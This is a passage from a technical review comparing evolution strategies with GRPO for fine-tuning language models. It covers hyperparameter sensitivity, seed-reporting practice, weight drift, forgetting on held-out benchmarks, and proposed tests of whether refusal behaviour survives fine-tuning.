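The VERL baselines that Qiu and colleagues added later undermine this argument. These runs used one default configuration for all seven models, without a search, and GRPO still beat the best of the tuned original baselines on six of them. By the standard they apply to ES, GRPO also has a single setting that works on every model.

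A setting that works on seven models transfers well between models, but measuring sensitivity requires varying it. When Kaya and Hashemi raised σ from 0.001 to 0.004 in EGGROLL, the final Countdown reward fell by 96% on Qwen3-0.6B and 86% on Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K, the smaller model's reward fell to almost zero. Values that are too low also do poorly, as in the Sudoku and length experiments. These results come from different models and tasks, but together they suggest that the usable range of σ is fairly narrow.

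Good hyperparameter values for ES have been similar across tasks and research groups. Qiu and colleagues mostly used a σ of 0.001, and Hoy and colleagues used 0.0015. By contrast, Hoy and colleagues' learning rate for GRPO was ten times the one in the VERL baselines. ES may therefore need less tuning on a new task, but a fair test would vary the settings of both methods over equally wide ranges.

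### Seven base models from two families

ES and GRPO in VERL both raised Countdown accuracy on all seven models, ES by 14 to 53 points and GRPO by 13 to 39. Both methods gained least on the same two small models. ES had larger gains in this comparison, but the comparison gives one accuracy per model and method, with no spread across seeds, and covers only the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

In other experiments, ES was the less reliable method on some base models, such as Llama-3.2-1B in Abdi and colleagues' Countdown runs and Qwen2.5-7B in Ba and colleagues' GSM8K runs.

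Results also vary much more between research groups than they usually do between seeds. For example, GRPO's Countdown accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B was about twice as high in Abdi and colleagues' runs as in Qiu and colleagues' VERL runs. Running more seeds with one group's code would not reveal this gap, so independent replication is at least as important as running more seeds.

### A reporting protocol

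The number of runs should depend on the claim. Five paired seeds can be enough to compare average scores, but comparing the spread of scores takes more seeds. The table assumes normally distributed scores and the same number of runs for each method.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one | Ratio of standard deviations needed for significance |
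|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 1.6 |

Ten runs per method is a sensible minimum for a claim about stability, since anything less can detect only very large differences. A paper that compares ES with reinforcement learning should also do the following:

1. State what the run seed changes, such as the perturbations, the sampled tokens or the order of the questions. Where possible, give both methods the same batches for each seed and analyze the differences within seeds.
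2. Score the untrained model separately for every run. If those scores differ, the evaluation is adding noise of its own.
3. Define a failed run before training starts, and include failures in the average and the standard deviation. Report the failure rate with an interval, because five runs without a failure are still compatible with a true rate of 45%.
4. Give each method the same tuning budget in GPU-hours, counting the runs that produced any "default" setting. Choose settings on validation data, then use new seeds for the final runs.
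5. Fix the stopping point or the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance, without looking at test scores.
6. Publish the score of every run along with the intervals, and correct for the number of comparisons.

Claims that a result holds across settings or base models need additional runs. To test settings, researchers can halve and double σ, α and the learning rate around the chosen values and report how far the score falls. To test base models, they can tune both methods on two or three models, freeze the settings, and test them on model families not used in the tuning.

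## Measuring drift and forgetting

A model that gets better at the training task can get worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. The risk is particularly high with ES because most of each update is random and moves the weights in directions unrelated to the task. How far the weights drift depends almost entirely on the settings. Studies report different amounts of forgetting, perhaps partly because their models drifted by different amounts.

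### How far noise alone moves the weights

Hoy and colleagues start with directions in which the reward doesn't change. The noise along such a direction tells us nothing about a member's score, so the z-scores Zₙ and the noise values zₙ are independent. One ES update changes a weight by (α/N) times the sum of Zₙzₙ. For given z-scores, that change is Gaussian with variance

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{N}$$

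because z-scoring makes the squares add up to N. Each update draws new noise, so the variances add up over T updates. Summing over d weights gives the expected squared distance from the starting point:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2dT}{N}$$

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence, with α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 updates per task. With 4 billion weights, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500 after the first task, or a distance of about 87. The table compares the predictions with the measurements and also lists accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

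| After training on | ES updates | ES distance, predicted | ES distance, measured | GRPO distance | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| MATH | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| Chemistry questions | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 | 73.8 | 78.3 |

The formula has no fitted constants and no terms that depend on the task. An ES run with random numbers for rewards would move the weights about as far, so the distance reflects the run's settings, not what the model learned. In a separate run of 500 updates on one task, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for Qwen3-4B and 2.4% faster for Llama-3.2-3B. GRPO's distance leveled off within about 50 steps.

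The main exceptions were the normalization gains, small sets of weights that rescale the model's internal values. Many of these gains moved quickly at first and then stopped, which Hoy and colleagues attribute to curvature in the reward. Ba and colleagues found that ES made many of its largest changes in the normalization gains, and they suggest that ES may adapt the model through them.

Rounding could explain part of both results. Normalization gains are often near 1, where bf16 numbers are about 0.004 apart below 1 and 0.008 apart above it, so small updates are lost to rounding and any change that remains is large. The largest change that Ba and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.01171875, is exactly three steps of 1/256, the bf16 spacing just below 1. In the 500-update Qwen run, one set of normalization gains never changed, which is easier to explain by rounding than by curvature.

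### Two different routes to similar accuracy

ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy on the individual tasks but changed the weights very differently. Under ES, 2% to 4% of the weights changed by less than 0.00001, compared with 88% under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also measured the stable rank of the changes, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 6/4, or 1.5. The average stable rank was about 1,100 for ES and between 60 and 103 for GRPO, so ES spread its changes over many more directions.

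The cosine between the total weight changes from ES and GRPO was between 0.0001 and 0.0003, so the changes were almost at right angles. Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no loss barrier between the two solutions. When they mixed the ES and GRPO weights in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, accuracy changed smoothly and sometimes exceeded that of both fine-tuned models. We would expect this if most of the difference between the two models lies in directions that barely affect these tasks.

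To find out which ES changes matter, Ba and colleagues took four trained models and restored the original value of every weight that had changed by 0.001 or less. This undid 62% to 79% of the changes but moved accuracy on the target task by less than half a point. They conclude that the gains come from a small subset of larger changes.

A random walk would produce much the same result even if no subset of weights were special. If the changes are Gaussian, the largest 21% of them account for about two thirds of the squared distance. Keeping only those changes would also preserve about two thirds of the useful part of the update, even if that part is spread evenly over all the weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this pattern. Resetting 79% of its changes left 70% of its squared distance. Resetting 93% of the changes in Llama-3.2-3B removed 3.3 points of its 4.0-point gain. A better test would be whether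 a second run with a new seed changes the same weights most.

### Low KL on one task and drift on several

KL divergence measures changes in the model's outputs, but only on the prompts a researcher chooses. In the experiment that rewarded short answers, Qiu and colleagues measured it on the training task and found less drift with ES than with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues measured it on all four of their tasks after each stage. The table shows the median KL divergence across three seeds for the task just trained ("on-task") and the average of the medians for the other three tasks ("off-task").

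| Stage | On-task, ES | On-task, GRPO | Off-task, ES | Off-task, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.200 | 0.381 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| MATH | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.215 | 0.009 |
| Chemistry questions | 1.100 | 0.117 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| BoolQ | 0.102 | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.026 |

After the first stage, ES had changed the model less on Countdown but about three times as much on the other tasks, so checking only Countdown would miss the larger change.

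The random walk explains how both can be true. For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence on a set of prompts is about ½δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the outputs on those prompts are to the weights. If δ is random, with variance α²T/N per weight, the average KL is

$$\frac{\alpha^2T}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$$

where tr F is the sum of F's diagonal entries. The formula is the same whether or not the prompts were used in training, so the random part of ES changes outputs on every task. GRPO concentrates its changes on the trained answers, and it can raise KL further there by making the model more certain of them. ES can therefore have the lower KL on the trained task and the higher KL elsewhere.

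Hoy and colleagues summarize the difference by dividing total off-task KL by total on-task KL for each seed. The ratio averaged 0.533 for ES (standard deviation 0.407) and 0.228 for GRPO (standard deviation 0.108). With only three seeds, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The median off-task KLs are stronger evidence, because they were higher under ES in all 12 combinations of stage and task.

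### How much the models forgot

Over the four tasks, ES lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.7 points, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it by 0.8 points. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the ES decline is about ten times the standard error of a single score. The decline was roughly proportional to the number of updates, as expected if the damage grows with the squared distance the weights have moved.

The scores showed the opposite pattern on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as length limits. ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. IFEval has only 541 prompts and a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither change is clear evidence of an effect.

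Models trained with ES also forgot some of what they had just learned. Averaged over three seeds, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% under ES by the end of the sequence, while it rose from 69.2% to 70.5% under GRPO. In a single repeat on Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. Some off-task effects were beneficial. On Qwen3-4B, ES raised accuracy on the chemistry questions from 63.8% to 69.5% before any chemistry training, perhaps because the earlier tasks had taught the model to give answers in a usable form.

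The damage from ES seems to come more from how far it moves the model than from the direction. Hoy and colleagues pushed the models further along each method's direction and tested them on MMLU and IFEval. Accuracy fell more per unit of distance along the GRPO direction than along the ES direction, which did about as much damage as a random one. We therefore can't tell which model has forgotten more by comparing how far the two methods moved them.

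Abdi and colleagues found forgetting when they trained a model on a single task. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 ES updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

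They suggest that GRPO's KL penalty helped protect the model. But Hoy and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their GRPO model didn't lose accuracy on MMLU either, so the penalty is probably not the main reason.

### The August 2026 objection

Ba and colleagues object that this evidence for forgetting comes from one model, one small training set and one held-out benchmark. They think overfitting to the 200 training questions explains it better. They tested the four models from their pass@k comparison, all trained on much larger sets of questions, and measured the average change on tasks outside the training set (five tasks for the three GSM8K models and four for the other).

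| Model | Pass@1, ES | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@32, ES | Pass@32, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +1.1 | +2.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

These results show that ES doesn't always cause broad forgetting. Ba and colleagues also say that ES did better than GRPO on held-out tasks. This is true of pass@32, but GRPO had higher pass@1 on all four models.

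The MMLU decline partly answers their objection, because it involves another model, more training tasks and a different benchmark. It doesn't rule out overfitting, since each of those tasks also had only 200 training questions. But the random walk alone can explain why HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown performance had leveled off, because it continues at the same rate whether or not the model is still improving.

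Differences in drift could also explain much of the disagreement. The formula gives a typical weight change of α√(T/N), where α is the step size, T the number of updates and N the population size. In the GSM8K runs of Ba and colleagues, which used a step size of 0.00025, a population of 32 and about 230 updates, the typical change was about 0.0007. In the Countdown run of Abdi and colleagues, it was 0.0013 after 200 updates and 0.0020 after 500. By the end of the four-task sequence, it was 0.0027. The sizes of the changes in the DeepSeek model suggest a typical change of about 0.0011, which is more than in the GSM8K runs but less than in the runs that showed clear forgetting.

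A direct test would be to train on 200 questions with the smaller step size and on all of GSM8K with the larger one. Forgetting should depend mostly on the size of the training set if overfitting causes it, and mostly on the step size if drift does. Ba and colleagues caution that ES may preserve abilities inconsistently when a model has to learn many tasks in a row.

### Limiting the damage

Stopping early is the easiest precaution. In the Countdown run, stopping at 200 updates would have avoided the later decline on HellaSwag with almost no loss of Countdown accuracy. Hoy and colleagues likewise limited ES to 100 updates per task because 300 caused sharp losses on earlier tasks, although the longer runs scored higher on each task by itself.

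Enlarging the population also helps. Four times as many members halve the distance if α and the number of updates stay the same. Smaller steps work too, but they need more updates to make the same progress. If progress is proportional to αT, we can rewrite the formula as

$$\frac{\alpha^2dT}{N}=\frac{(\alpha T)^2\,d}{NT}$$

Here NT is the total number of evaluations. Halving the distance for the same progress therefore takes four times as many evaluations, whether they are used for a larger population or for more updates with smaller steps.

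One can also estimate the damage before training by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of α√(T/N) to a few copies of the base model and running the held-out tests on them. For 500 updates with the usual settings, that standard deviation is about 0.002. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the useful part of the update, but a large drop in accuracy would be a good reason to change the settings.

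Researchers can measure forgetting by testing the unperturbed model on held-out tasks at regular intervals during training, perhaps every 50 updates. The tests should cover general knowledge, instruction following and anything the model learned in earlier fine-tuning. A 500-question test has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so detecting small losses requires a larger test or a question-by-question comparison with the base model. KL divergence on off-task prompts can give an earlier warning, but it doesn't show whether the answers have become worse.

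Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, tested a more thorough remedy, ESRL, which keeps the random noise out of the final weights. It perturbs a fixed copy of the model, the anchor, and has each perturbed version answer the same question. It treats the most common answer as correct, then uses backpropagation to make the main model more likely to produce the responses that reached that answer. A KL penalty keeps the main model close to the original, and after each block of questions the current main model replaces the anchor.

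When Qwen3-0.6B was trained on mathematics, general knowledge and medicine in sequence, it lost less of its earlier ability with ESRL than with the comparison methods. ESRL's perturbations affect only the answers used for training, so they never accumulate in the weights as they do in ordinary ES. However, ESRL needs the memory for backpropagation, so it gives up the main advantage of ES. The sequential test used only this one small model.

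Other remedies are less well tested. Resetting small weight changes preserved accuracy on the training task, but that doesn't show whether it restores lost abilities. At a threshold of 0.001, it shortened the total distance by only 6% to 17%. One could also pull the weights slightly back toward the base model after every update. A pull of 1% would limit the random part of the squared distance to about what 50 ordinary updates produce, but it would also weaken what the model learns and require a second copy of the weights in memory.

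### Whether refusals survive

Little direct evidence supports Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that ES is better at preserving a model's ethical guardrails. None of the held-out tests above measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so stable scores on them don't show whether ES preserves those guardrails.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) treats safety behavior as fragile under ordinary fine-tuning, even when the new training data are harmless. It cites research arguing that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a small change in the model could turn a refusal into compliance. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning also distorts the internal structure behind refusals, most strongly in the middle and later layers.

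We can't tell from these findings whether ES is safer than GRPO. If refusals depend on only a few directions in the weights, most of the random movement will be in other directions. But the movement is large, and a reward for arithmetic won't correct any damage to refusals. Whether the model still refuses could therefore depend as much on the number of updates and the step size as on the choice of ES or GRPO.

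Abdi and colleagues have released their ES models, so researchers could test whether ES fine-tuning changes refusals without training anything. The test should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, since drift could make a model refuse too little or too much. It should compare each ES model with the base model and with copies of the base model that have random noise added to their weights, equal in size to the ES model's weight change. Drift is the cause if the noisy copies also lose their refusals, while something about learning the task is responsible if only the ES model does.

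Until such results exist, anyone using ES on a model that the public will use should test refusals at every checkpoint. Mixing safety examples into the training data is common in ordinary fine-tuning. ES users can do the same by adding harmful requests to each batch and rewarding refusals, and adding harmless requests and rewarding answers. Each update then takes more compute, because every member of the population has to answer the extra prompts.
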